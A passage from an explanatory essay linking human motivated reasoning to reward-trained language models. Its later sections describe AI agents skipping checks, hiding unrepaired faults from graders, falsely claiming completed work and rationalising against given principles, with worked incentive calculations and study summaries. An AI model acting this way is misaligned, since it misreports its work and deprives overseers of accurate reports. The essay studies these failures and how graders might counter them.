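However, the designer could also have the attractive thought "if I find the fault now, I will save three months". For a related reason, Charlie Steiner, a reader of Byrnes's essay, doubted that the bias is fundamental. A mind that could evaluate a thought according to context would not have to treat an imagined failure as bad news. Byrnes replied that in the brain, planning and brainstorming send the same kind of query to the same system. The thought "the widget will fail" is a reason to drop the plan when someone is choosing what to do, but it is what she needs when she is looking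 for faults. Byrnes was not very confident that one could separate these two modes, even in a machine.

Researchers could settle part of this for people by giving all participants the same design and randomly telling half of them that they will have to repair any fault they find. If Byrnes is right, that half should list fewer faults and give up sooner, even though both halves know the same amount about widgets.

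### Is the reward at fault, or the learning?

Alexander collected his readers' objections in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. A commenter called Fox thinks the lion puzzle rests on a mistake about reinforcement learning. A learner should compare an action with the other actions available in the same state. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, however unpleasant the run. When part of the state is hidden, a learner can rely on its belief state only if its beliefs follow the rules of probability. A reward learner therefore does best by believing there is a lion when there is one, much as the theorem on free information implies. Fox says reward could, in principle, train the visual cortex to recognise lions.

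Fox suspects that people who leave tax letters shut have a faulty reward rather than a faulty way of learning. Opening a letter hurts them more than they expect to gain from it, as it does for the translator with the concave curve. Fox compares this to an office where it is hard to tell whether the person who brings bad news also caused it. Blaming the messenger makes some sense until people have enough experience to distinguish bringing bad news from causing it. With more letters, the translator should learn that the letters do not create the debts they list.

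That suggests a way to tell the two faults apart. The tax office could send each taxpayer a monthly note of how much she had saved by opening her letters promptly. The note should change the translator's behaviour if she had failed to connect the savings with the letters, but not if the pain of opening them is greater than the savings.

Alexander agrees that a perfect reasoner would not have his problem, but he doubts the brain is one. While on a diet, he visited friends who sometimes leave brownies on their kitchen counter. He was afraid he would eat them if he saw them, but he was also sorry to miss them. As he walked through, he glanced towards the edge of the counter, where the brownies were least likely to be, though a single consistent reasoner would have had no reason to look there.

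Other readers argued that a learner that maximises total reward will want to see a lion, because overlooking it avoids a fright but risks death. If mistaking a lion for a bush carries a 50% chance of a mauling worth −1,000, the mistake lowers expected reward by 500 to avoid a fright worth −10. This explains why good eyesight is useful, but not how an individual could learn that it is. As Byrnes remarks in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an animal, unlike Pac-Man, usually can't go on learning after something eats it.

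Delay is a more promising explanation. A sore foot hurts at every step and a lion attacks within seconds, but the tax office may take years to collect its money. In politics, the harm from a mistaken belief is spread over millions of people. If people learn badly from late or faint consequences, they will learn to look for lions but to leave tax letters unopened. That would explain the difference without distinguishing perception from behaviour.

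Alexander replies with the example of an investor who buys Bitcoin, plans to keep it until he retires, and checks the price every day. A green arrow pointing up makes him feel clever and rich, and a red arrow pointing down makes him feel stupid and poor. He dies at 64 without ever selling, so no later reward or punishment depends on what he saw, yet he never starts to see green arrows on days when the price falls.

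Records from Vanguard and Barclays strengthen this reply, because they showed that investors log in less after the market falls. If an investor will never sell, staying away and misreading the arrow would spare him the same pain, and neither would hurt him later. The delay and the feedback are the same for both, so they cannot explain why he learns to stay away but not to misread the arrow.

The example is consistent with reward training vision. The investor uses the same eyes to read traffic lights, so a change that made him see red arrows as green might also get him killed at a crossing. Alexander accepts that reward might shape vision at this general level. Opening a financial app is a much narrower action, so a person can learn to avoid it without making anything else worse.

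### Do people fail to see threats?

All of this assumes that people see unwelcome things correctly. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, which reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants saw a striped pattern on a screen for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew that if it tilted in one of those directions, they had a one in three chance of getting a painful electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers did not affect the shock, and correct answers could earn money, so they had good reason to report what they saw. The direction linked to the shock changed during the experiment, which rules out a simple preference for left or right.

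In the other experiments, participants stood to lose money. The last column shows how much less accurate they were when the pattern was bad news.

| Task | Participants | Bad news | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One striped pattern | 60 | possible shock | 4.1 points |
| One striped pattern | 221 | possible loss of money | 16.5 points |
| Eight striped patterns in a row | 426 | possible loss of money | 4.3 points |
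| More red dots or more blue | 407 | possible loss of money | 8.5 points |
| One striped pattern | 300 | certain loss of 50p | about 14 points |
| One striped pattern | 300 | missing a gain of 50p | about −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, participants identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. People seem to overlook some threats, but participants did so mainly when the pattern was hard to make out. In the shock experiment, the bias was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others, and the smaller bias could be due to chance.

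These results count against the strict hypothesis that reward only determines which evidence people take in. Everyone saw the same pattern for the same short time, and the wish still made a difference. A defender could say that participants had to reconstruct the pattern from memory, and that the wish affected how they searched that memory. That may be true of the eight patterns, which participants had to combine over four seconds, but it is less convincing for a single flash.

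The bias also does not seem to be learned. Receiving a shock or losing money did not change how biased participants were on later trials. If they had been learning from the relief of deciding that a pattern was harmless, the bias should have grown with practice, but it grew only in the experiment with eight patterns and not in the other three where the researchers checked. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that this kind of wishful thinking is closer to an automatic process, limited only by how clear the evidence is.

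Brain recordings are evidence against learned blindness. In *Aversive learning shapes neuronal orientation tuning in human visual cortex*, McTeague and colleagues (2015) showed 15 people striped patterns at various angles and paired one angle with an unpleasant noise. The visual cortex began responding more strongly to that angle and less strongly to the angles nearest to it. *Beyond Threat* lists several other studies with a similar increase. But a stronger response doesn't necessarily mean better sight. According to *Associative learning shapes visual discrimination in a web-based classical conditioning task* (Stegmann, Andreatta and colleagues, 2021), some studies found that people got better at telling threatening signals from safe ones, and others found that they got worse.

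In an essay on dopamine, Byrnes proposes that a visual area that helps pick out objects has its own reward signal, which is high when something frightening or exciting appears. When a person spots a lion in the grass, the planning parts of her brain get a negative reward signal, while this area is rewarded for finding the lion. His evidence is that dopamine in the region this area connects to rises after unpleasant events. He has since marked the essay as containing important errors, so the proposal is best treated as a conjecture. If it is right, reward does train part of perception, but by rewarding it for finding threats. Opening an email would depend on the ordinary reward signal, which is negative for threats.

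### Thoughts that won't go away

Worry is the most serious problem for any theory on which unpleasant thoughts die out. Byrnes describes a parent whose child has missed a curfew. She brainstorms one horrible possibility after another, wondering whether he is injured, then arrested, then murdered. On the widget account, she should have stopped at once, unless she secretly wants her child to be in danger. Byrnes rejects that explanation for nearly all parents.

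His answer is involuntary attention. When an arm itches badly, he suggests, the itch restricts which thoughts are possible. The person can throw out an unpleasant thought about it, but its replacement will also be about the itch, and may even be the same thought again. Anxiety works in the same way on his account. The parent's brain keeps rejecting terrible thoughts and keeps producing new ones, because the feeling of anxiety leaves room for little else. (Dayan and Huys have a different explanation, in which a brake on such thoughts has failed.)

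Byrnes counts attention as involuntary whenever anything but the main reward system controls it, so a supporter can credit reward when an unpleasant thought disappears and blame involuntary attention when it persists. Two other parts of the theory are similarly flexible. Byrnes says people sometimes want to fail, like small children who pretend they can't do something easy, so a person who dwells on failure may be getting what she wants. He also writes, in the introduction to his series, that the rule that people do things exactly when the thought of them has positive valence "should feel almost tautological". If we can learn a thought's valence only by seeing whether the thinker acts on it, the valence cannot explain the action.

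One reader objected that the essay treats rumination as a small exception when it may be central, because brains evolved mainly to prevent disasters. Byrnes gives rumination a larger role elsewhere. In a comment on *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an essay on the same question, he calls involuntary attention a "hack-y workaround" that keeps certain problems on people's minds, because they would otherwise ignore even urgent ones.

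This could become a testable prediction if we could tell when the workaround was active without relying on the thought's persistence. Byrnes mentions one possible sign, which is that the unattractive thoughts that seem to break his rule also produce bodily arousal, such as a racing heart. The translator should then forget the letter on days when it causes only a dull reluctance, and lie awake over it when her heart is pounding. Researchers could measure arousal when people first receive bad news and see whether it predicts who avoids the subject and who broods on it. If they then lowered arousal with a drug, brooding should turn into avoidance. If people brooded just as much, this kind of involuntary attention would not explain the brooding.

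Another of Alexander's readers suggests that evolution made "there might be a lion" more frightening than "there is a lion", so that checking brings relief. This is the convex curve, and it would explain why people turn their heads. But it also implies that the translator, who at three in the morning suffers most from suspicion, would open the letter. Neither a convex curve nor involuntary attention explains by itself why people who worry often do not check. Byrnes's account can explain both the worry and the failure to check, since anxiety may keep the translator's thoughts on the letter while the thought of opening it still repels her.

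### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

According to a rival theory, which Alexander associates with the biologist Robert Trivers, people deceive themselves to deceive others. Someone who sincerely believes she deserves the larger share will argue for it more convincingly than someone who is lying, so evolution favoured people with self-serving beliefs. If the translator could convince herself that the letter was a mistake, she could easily tell her husband that all was well.

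Alexander thinks this may explain why people deceive themselves, but not how. Humans have about 20,000 genes, each of which codes for a protein, and most of these proteins do basic jobs such as setting how flexible a kidney cell's membrane is. It is very hard for such genes to specify a strategy for handling inconvenient facts. Learning from reward already exists for other purposes, and it could produce self-deception without needing a mechanism of its own.

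*Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues that the social theory also predicts motivated reasoning in the wrong cases. A man playing a computer game at ten in the evening tells himself that this turn is a bad place to stop and that half an hour less sleep won't matter, even though nobody else is there to persuade. People also insist that they did nothing wrong when an apology would clearly serve them better. The theory does fit a man who arrives two hours late to collect his partner, since he will defend himself better if he believes he had a good reason.

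The essay proposes instead that people have an old, short-sighted planner and a newer one that looks further ahead. The old planner searches for anything that will keep good feelings coming, and sometimes finds a thought that also satisfies the newer one. A reader objected that people also overrate their lottery tickets, which gains them nothing in the short term unless the belief is itself a benefit. Anyone who accepts belief-based utility would count it as one. Byrnes goes further, arguing that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation because it is the default for a mind that searches for thoughts that seem good. He therefore expects it in some future AI systems too.

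The experiments with striped patterns are evidence against a purely social theory. Participants had no one to persuade by misjudging a tilt, and they risked losing money. But Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Schwardmann and van der Weele as evidence that the wish to be persuasive does lead people to deceive themselves. Both theories can be right, because approval is also a reward. Evolution might have made winning arguments pleasant, and people might then learn to deceive themselves because it helps them win.

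Looking away may even work best in social life. One of Alexander's readers points out that refusing to look at a lion doesn't stop it, but a person who avoids her neighbour's eye may escape a lecture. If people learn early that not noticing can make trouble go away, they could carry the habit over to opening envelopes, where it doesn't help. To separate the theories, researchers would need to vary whether anyone else will hear about a belief. The social theory predicts much less bias in private, while the learning theory predicts about the same amount in private as in public if the belief is equally pleasant.

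### Learning to check

Few people deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. Byrnes attributes this to ordinary learning. If the translator wrongly believes she packed hers, she gets wet that same day. That makes credit assignment easy, and after a few such days she checks her bag out of habit. But a mistaken belief about tax policy changes almost nothing in her own life, so she never learns from it.

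The umbrella is an imperfect comparison, because nobody dreads an empty bag as she dreads a tax demand. A fair test needs something unpleasant whose consequences arrive quickly, and the experiment with coloured dots comes closer to that. Participants saw 100 dots for up to 40 seconds and had to say whether more were red or blue, with a possible loss of money attached to one colour. They could check as carefully as they liked, and the bonus for a correct answer was either 5 pence or 10 pounds. About 9% said they always counted the dots, 38% sometimes and 53% never. Those who always counted spent 14.4 seconds on each picture, were right 88% of the time and showed little or no wishful thinking. Those who never counted spent 3.1 seconds and were right 73% of the time.

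The larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted, but not among those who never did. It also did not help in the earlier experiments, where participants concentrated harder for it but could not look for longer. The money seems to have made people more accurate by getting them to check, and to have done little to correct their beliefs directly. However, participants chose whether to count and were not told after each answer whether they were right, so the experiment shows that checking can reduce wishful thinking but not how people acquire the habit.

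When experience does not teach this habit, Byrnes suggests changing the feelings involved. The designer's search for faults totaled −3. If she stops treating a faulty design as a judgment of herself, the thought of failure might go from −5 to −3. If she also takes pride in being someone who tests her plans, or works among people who admire it, that might add another 2. The search would then total +1, and she could keep going. Byrnes also thinks prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help a little with subjects like politics, because bettors lose money when they are wrong.

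## How reward training could teach an AI to pass over facts

The translator learns to leave letters unopened because reading them spoils her evenings. A language model, a program that reads and writes text, may have no feelings, but it could still learn a similar habit. Learning from reward requires only a number, and developers give many of these models one by scoring their work during training.

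### One score for a whole attempt

A language model first learns to predict text, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. In reward training, developers give it a task, such as fixing a program. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and may also call tools, for example to open a file or run a test. When it gives its answer, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt.

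In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times. The simplest version compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group.

Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose six of eight attempts score 1 and two score 0. The average is 0.75, so each step in the six good attempts gets an advantage of +0.25 and each step in the two bad ones gets −0.75. A pointless detour in a good attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel out, because useful steps appear more often in attempts that score well.

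A model takes a cognitive action when it writes "run the tests once more", or when it drops a possible problem with date formats and moves on. Training changes how often the model takes these actions, as it does for any other step, whether or not the model feels anything. A fact is inconvenient for the model if it lowers the score of the attempts in which it comes up.

According to Byrnes, learning from prediction stops people from misreading what is in front of them. That protection is weaker in a model trained on a score, because the training can change the same internal settings that the model uses to read a test result. So the model could in principle learn to misread, as in Alexander's puzzle about lions. But a model that misreads test results will usually write worse programs and score lower, while skipping a test may not lower its score at all.

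### A check that doesn't pay

Suppose a coding agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, has finished a program and could run one last check. For illustration, say the program has a fault 30% of the time, the check always finds it, and the agent can repair half of these faults. A program that seems to work earns a reward of 1, and an honest report of an unrepaired fault earns 0.2. If the agent hands in a faulty program without mentioning the fault, the grader catches it 20% of the time and gives 0, and otherwise it gives 1.

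Checking and reporting honestly: 0.7 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.88

Not checking: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94

The agent scores higher without the check, although the check carries no penalty of its own and would lead it to repair 15 programs in every 100. If half of its attempts include the check, the average score is 0.91. Attempts with the check average 0.03 below that and attempts without it 0.03 above, so training makes the agent less likely to check. Scores vary so much that it would take about 150 attempts of each kind to distinguish the difference from chance, but a training run can include many thousands.

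If the grader catches a share c of the hidden faults, not checking earns 1 − 0.3c. Checking earns 0.88, so the agent does better to check only when c is above 40%, which is twice the share the grader catches here.

This seems to contradict the theorem that free information never hurts on average. But the theorem assumes that looking leaves every option open, and an honest agent that knows about a fault has to report it. An agent that is willing to lie can check, repair what it can and hide the rest:

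0.7 + 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.97

Checking raises this agent's score by 0.03, because the agent repairs some faults that the grader would have caught. If it could repair nothing, it would score 0.94 with or without checking. The model's behaviour before training may therefore affect what it learns. A model that already reports every fault it finds can raise its score only by finding fewer, while training will favour hiding in a model that sometimes hides faults.

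### Punishing lies can make ignorance pay

Developers would want to punish an agent for hiding a fault it knew about. Suppose that whenever the grader catches a hidden fault, it reads the agent's log and subtracts a fine f if the agent had found the fault. Checking and hiding now earns 0.97 − 0.03f. Not checking still earns 0.94, because an agent that never checked didn't lie deliberately and so isn't fined. Once the fine is above 1, not checking earns the most.

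| What the agent does | No fine | Fine of 4 for known faults | Fine of 4 for any fault it fails to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Checks and hides what it can't repair | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Doesn't check | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Penalizing the agent for known faults stops it from lying but leaves it ignorant. Honest checking earns the most reward only if the grader also penalizes the agent for faults it would have found by looking, and the penalty is above 3.

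Developers could instead reward honest reports more. In the example, honest checking beats not looking if the reward for a report is above 0.6, and beats hiding if it is above 0.8. But then the agent gains little by repairing a fault instead of reporting it, so it may start to report faults it could have repaired. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of cheating: penalties alone can favour concealment, but rewarding honest reports or removing the reward for cheating need not.

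*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes the legal doctrine of wilful blindness, which applies when a firm knows that something is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A firm that merely fails to ask is negligent, not wilfully blind. The paper suggests looking for a cheap and reliable test that the firm chose not to run. A grader could look for the same thing in an agent's log without having to decide whether the agent skipped the test on purpose. This is useful because an agent may skip a test only because skipping it has scored well before.

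Establishing what an agent knew is harder. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers usually have no precise access to a model's beliefs, so a score based on behaviour cannot directly reward the answers the model believes. In practice, a penalty for known faults applies only to faults that left a trace, such as a failed test or a sentence in the chain of thought. An agent could escape the penalty by not running the test, or by dropping a suspicion before writing it down. This is the part of the example most like the translator putting her letter in a drawer.

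Some developers reward a model for investigating. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a model to judge whether another agent has completed a task on a computer. If only correct verdicts were rewarded, the judge would score the same for a correct verdict whether or not it had investigated, so the researchers also reward it for investigating at least once. However, the judge may also earn this reward with a check that could never have found anything.

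### Graders who see only part of the work

The grader in the example misses most hidden faults, and real graders can miss false statements altogether. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two attempts to deliver audio clips. In both, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the system refused. One agent apologised for the error, while the other falsely said that it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the task, and both received full marks because the grader checked only where the clips ended up. The scores neither rewarded nor penalised the false statement, but a grader who read the messages and liked good news would have rewarded it.

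A reader of *Why Motivated Reasoning?* compares motivated reasoning to reward hacking, getting a reward without doing the intended task. In both, a process that generates proposals learns to satisfy the process that evaluates them. The reader wonders whether frightened children who cover their eyes are doing the same, since they block out the warning without removing the danger.

Some facts are also easier to grade than others. A test can show that a program is faulty, but no number of tests can show that it is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a reward that pays b whenever a model calls a program correct, which nobody verifies. It pays r if the model calls the program buggy and gives an input on which it fails. Suppose the program is buggy and the model finds a working example with probability p. Saying "correct" earns b for certain, and looking for the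 bug earns p · r on average, so looking pays if

p · r / b > 1.

If a model has a 70% chance of finding a bug when it looks for one, finding it must earn at least 1.43 times as much reward as saying there are none, or training will favor saying there are none. The worse the model is at finding bugs, the more it gains by saying there are none instead of looking.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule by training small models on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. The model never gave up on the honest answer when the ratio was above 1. It gave up in most runs below 1, but recovered in some runs just below 1 because it got better at finding proof before it stopped trying. When the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, the model had no incentive to improve, and it gave up in all nine runs below 1.

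Rewarding bad news more, to get agents to look for faults, can also lead them to report faults that don't exist. At a ratio of 3, both code models learned to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

In the runs on simpler logic puzzles that ended in bluffing, the models stopped working out proofs that would have contradicted their answers, but their internal activity still differed between true and false cases. A simple classifier fitted to that activity before the training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart afterwards. The translator is in much the same position if she leaves the letter shut but still suspects what it says.

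### Short answers and confident ones

Developers often want shorter reasoning because long reasoning costs time and money. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, trained models on mathematics with a reward that falls with the length of an attempt and with the number of words such as "wait" and "hmm". A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct one earns

1 − α₁ · f(reflection) − α₂ · f(length),

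where f runs from 0 to 1, depending on how the attempt compares with other correct attempts at the same problem, and the two α's set the size of the penalties.

Suppose α₁ is 0.1 and all attempts are equally long. A correct answer loses 0.027 in reward if it contains one standard deviation less reflection than usual, and 0.073 if it contains one standard deviation more. If the model is right 90% of the time with less reflection, the extra reflection increases its average reward only if it raises accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

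After this training, the smaller of two models wrote 53% less and its accuracy rose by 5.8%, while the larger wrote 35% less and its accuracy rose by 2.7%. Much of the reflection had evidently been useless, and *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) cites a finding that checks made after a first answer rarely change it. But Yu and colleagues warn that other methods of shortening the reasoning often suppress useful reflection and make answers less accurate.

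A check can be worth keeping even if it almost never changes the score. Suppose attempts are scored from 0 to 1, and a check finds a serious fault once in 500 attempts but lowers the score by 0.01 every time because of its length. Even if the grader catches every such fault, avoiding them adds at most 0.002 to the average score, which is less than the length penalty, so training will tend to remove the check. In real use, the fault might do a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, but the score can't reflect that difference.

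Rewards can also favour confidence. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models had to find an object that disproves a mathematical claim, or answer that they had none. One reward gave credit only for complete success, and another gave partial credit for an object that met some of the conditions. The models succeeded about half the time with either reward. When they failed, they tended to abstain under the strict reward and to offer a wrong object under partial credit. If every attempt gets some reward, training does little to teach a model to notice that it has failed.

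### Excuses copied from people

A model might also learn to pass over facts from human writing, without ever being rewarded for it. People rationalise in letters, memoirs and online arguments, and a model that predicts such text well must be able to write it. If this were the only cause, the habit should already be present before reward training. It should also appear more often on subjects that people find unpleasant, such as their taxes, than on subjects that graders penalise.

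Reward and human writing can work together as causes, because reward can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, and human writing gives it many excuses to try. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that rewarding models for behaviour that conflicted with instructions they were given later led them to write justifications for it. Human writing also contains audits, bug reports and confessions, so a model has examples of acknowledging unwelcome facts to copy too.

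### Looking pays, but the model doesn't learn to look

Fox distinguishes between a faulty reward and a faulty way of learning. The worked example has a faulty reward, because the AI gets more reward for staying ignorant. In other cases the way of learning is faulty, and training fails to teach the AI to look at the facts even though looking would get more reward.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. After lifting two of the four cups without finding it, the agent knows that the cylinder is under one of the other two. If it guesses, it is right half the time, and if it lifts another cup first, it can be certain. Rewarding correct answers therefore favours lifting another cup, unless the penalty for doing so is large. But a lucky guess gets as much credit as an answer backed by evidence.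 If two attempts begin with the same two useful lifts and then end in guesses, training will strengthen those lifts in the attempt that guesses right and weaken them in the one that guesses wrong.

Even before the training, agents in this study answered too early. On one set of games, they gave 64 to 97% of their answers before the evidence was sufficient, and a reward for correct answers alone made them less accurate on average. Sin and colleagues then used a reward that depended on the evidence. At each step, the simulator computed which answers were still possible and rewarded the agent for continuing if there were several, or for answering if there was only one. On three benchmarks, the share of attempts in which the agent answered with enough evidence rose from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12%, and from 36% to 74%.

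The agents also wrote down which answers they thought were possible. Before training, they often listed several and answered anyway, but afterwards they almost never did. They had learned to act on what they already believed, which the translator also struggles to do, but they had not become consistently better at judging what the evidence allowed. The method also requires a simulator that can identify which answers the evidence leaves open, and few real tasks come with one.

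Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, describe how an agent that is bad at both asking questions and using the answers can stay bad at both for many training steps. Suppose a medical agent could raise its chance of a correct diagnosis from 40% to 80% by asking a good question and using the answer. If it uses answers only one time in ten, asking the question raises that chance by only 4 percentage points on average, so training hardly reinforces asking it. If it asks few good questions, it gets little practice in using the answers. Zou and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the weaker the agent's present abilities are, the less it can improve at each step.

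A model's score can rise even as it learns to pass over facts. In a simulated clinic, training raised a model's accuracy from 41% to 61%. The researchers then replaced every reply from the patient with "unknown". The untrained model's accuracy fell by almost 11 points, and the trained model's by only 5.5. The trained model had become better at guessing from the opening description and relied less on the patient's replies, which a developer who watched only the score would have missed.

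This agent resembles the memory networks that stopped storing colours because storing them had seldom helped. Nobody had punished it for hearing bad news. Zou and colleagues corrected much of the problem by giving more credit to questions that brought new information and to steps that used it well. This raised the final score in 27 of 28 cases in the main comparisons.

### Will capable systems correct themselves?

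Byrnes expects some of this bias in any AI that can steer its own thinking. In *Valence & Beliefs* he argues that an AI's wishes can affect what it finds out if it can use its full intelligence and motivation to decide what to think about and learn from. Designers can avoid the bias by withholding that ability, but the AI then loses much of its capacity to learn and discover things. He gave GPT-4 as an example of an AI without that ability. Models that are trained with reward to reason and choose tools have since moved some way towards having it.

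He also thinks the bias may not matter much, because a sufficiently capable AI would notice that accurate beliefs are useful and learn many habits that compensate for it. He half-jokingly suggests sending such an AI to classes in clear thinking, and adds that it would probably enroll itself or invent the lessons.

A more general argument against the worry is that ignorance lowers reward when the score depends on the truth. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* asks how AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, overcame the fear of looking at the hidden parts of the map. The reader assumes that AlphaStar learned to scout, and a simple calculation shows why it should. Suppose the opponent is preparing an attack in 30% of games. The program wins 60% of games without an attack, 20% of games with an attack it hasn't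 seen coming, and 45% of games with one it has. It then wins 48% of games if it doesn't scout and 55.5% if it does. Seeing an army lowers the program's expected result, but it is more likely to lose if it misses the army, and the score doesn't penalize it for looking.

*InfoAgent* (2025), a paper on training a search agent, tested an added reward for partial progress and concluded that a reward for correct answers was enough to teach most of the skills the agent needed. The paper notes that its training questions were relatively simple, so the result may not hold for harder searches.

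Not every grading mistake teaches an agent to avoid facts. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an agent rewarded for true answers does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely, and this can still hold if the grader's errors are random. If the errors follow a pattern that the agent can learn, it may gain by exploiting that pattern. The grader in the worked example errs in a regular pattern, always overlooking faults and never inventing them.

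StarCraft has no such grader, since a player who ignores an army loses to it. The same is true of a program that must pass thorough tests. It is less true of a research summary, a safety review or pension advice, where a mistake may come to light years later or not at all. As in Byrnes's umbrella example, training will probably teach an AI to check for mistakes when they would quickly lower its score.

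His forecast therefore depends on whether such habits carry over to other tasks. An agent that has learned to check its work on thousands of programs with reliable tests may also check its work when it writes a safety review. Or it may learn to recognise which tasks have reliable tests and check its work only on those. A more capable agent should be better at both, so we can't predict from capability alone which it will learn. Developers could find out by training an agent on a mixture of tasks with strict and lax graders, then measuring how often it checks its work on new tasks where it can't tell which kind of grader it has.

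## What experiments on language models have found

A language model can neglect a fact by never looking for it, by giving it too little weight, or by leaving it out of what it tells the user. The translator's husband could not tell such failings apart, but researchers can log every file a model opens, read its chain of thought and measure its internal activity. But most experiments show only one of these failings, and many begin when the model already has the fact.

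To show that a model learned the habit from reward, researchers also need to compare the model before and after reward training, or compare models trained with different rewards, but few have done this.

### Rewarded one way and instructed the other

Howe and Carroll made such a comparison in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, separately in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on robbing a bank. In the other four, it gave harmless advice. In two of these, it recommended either a safe option or a gamble, and they rewarded the safe option in one setting and the gamble in the other. In the remaining two, it recommended either a payoff now or a larger one later, again with opposite rewards.

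The model trained on about 230 questions, going through them ten times. On each pass, it wrote 16 responses to every question, and training made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and responses like the lowest-scoring one less likely. The score depended on the answer and the format, but not on the reasoning.

Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models about 60 new questions each, along with written principles that opposed their training. In all five settings, the models followed the principles less as training went on, and increasingly argued that they were following them. One model, trained to prefer immediate payoffs and then told to follow principles about long-term benefit, still recommended the immediate payoff. It played down the larger, later one by suggesting that "I may not even need it in a year". Another concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for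 society because it would make people angry and raise awareness of racism.

The model trained to gamble explained its principles away, and so did the model trained to play safe when its principles favoured risk. A tendency to gamble from before the training could explain the first result but not the second.

To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples. The ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. In one case, one rating was 1 and the other was 5. All 50 examples came from a single round of training in a single setting, so the check is weak evidence of how well the larger model rated the reasoning about harmful requests.

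The ratings may also add less than they seem to, because a response that claims to follow the principles but recommends what they forbid must contain a bad argument somewhere. Fully genuine reasoning declined almost in step with obedience to the principles. The experiment therefore shows clearly that reward changed the models' answers and that justifications came with the change, but it shows less clearly that the models became worse at weighing reasons.

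The trained models may have learned only which answer to give and then written reasoning to support it, or they may have learned to write one-sided arguments because training reinforced entire high-scoring responses, including the reasoning. To tell which, researchers could ask the models to list points for and against each option without recommending either. If the lists were still one-sided, the training would have changed more than the final answer.

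Under either possibility, the models behaved more like the people in Kunda's account, who build a case for a conclusion they want, than like the translator, who learns to drop a thought. The models had the principles in front of them, so the experiment can't show a failure to look.

The prompts may have encouraged this. In the four harmless settings, the model had to state what it believed was the correct answer before working through the principles. Anyone who has to name a choice before discussing the rules is likely to defend it. Howe and Carroll reply that the model had already read the principles when it named its answer. When they told the models simply to follow the principles, the models obeyed more often, but in most settings they still obeyed less as training went on, and the justifications usually increased, though less steadily.

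Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so they could not estimate how much the results would vary between runs. Llama 3 8B is also much smaller and older than the models people now use as agents, and its training rewarded only the behaviour that the principles later opposed. A developer is more likely to reward bad behaviour by accident, in a small share of cases, and Howe and Carroll ask whether a share of 5% would have a similar effect. They also found that the justifications sometimes misled a small model that checked the answers.

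### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A model's internal activity can reveal influences that its written reasoning omits. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, or a tag marking one option as correct. They called a model's reasoning motivated if the model chose the hinted option with the hint but a different option without it. They focused on cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint.

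They then trained a classifier to identify the hinted option from the models' internal activity. For two of the models, it was right more than 86% of the time at the end of the reasoning, compared with 20 to 25% for guessing. It could identify the hinted option even when the model had not chosen it. In one test, the classifier was almost always right at the start of the reasoning, little better than chance in the middle, and right about 95% of the time near the end, so the model seemed to return to the hint as it settled on an answer.

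Another classifier predicted whether the hint would change the model's answer, using activity from before the model had written any reasoning. Given one case in which the hint would change the answer and one in which it wouldn't, the classifier identified which was which 65 to 82% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the hint. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* reports similar results for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using activity from early in its reasoning.

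These studies come closest to showing that a model has a fact and omits it. But a classifier can sometimes extract information that the model doesn't use. A hint also differs from a wish. An expert's opinion, for example, is evidence, so a model that changes its answer because of one may be reasoning well and only leaving the reason out of its explanation. The hint that changed the most answers was the model's supposed earlier answer, but the prompt for that hint asked the model to explain its reasoning, so a model that defends the answer is partly following instructions.

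The studies also compare a model with and without a hint, but none compares a model before and after reward training. So they can show that something in the prompt influenced the reasoning, but not that reward training caused the model to hide that influence.

### Playing a part

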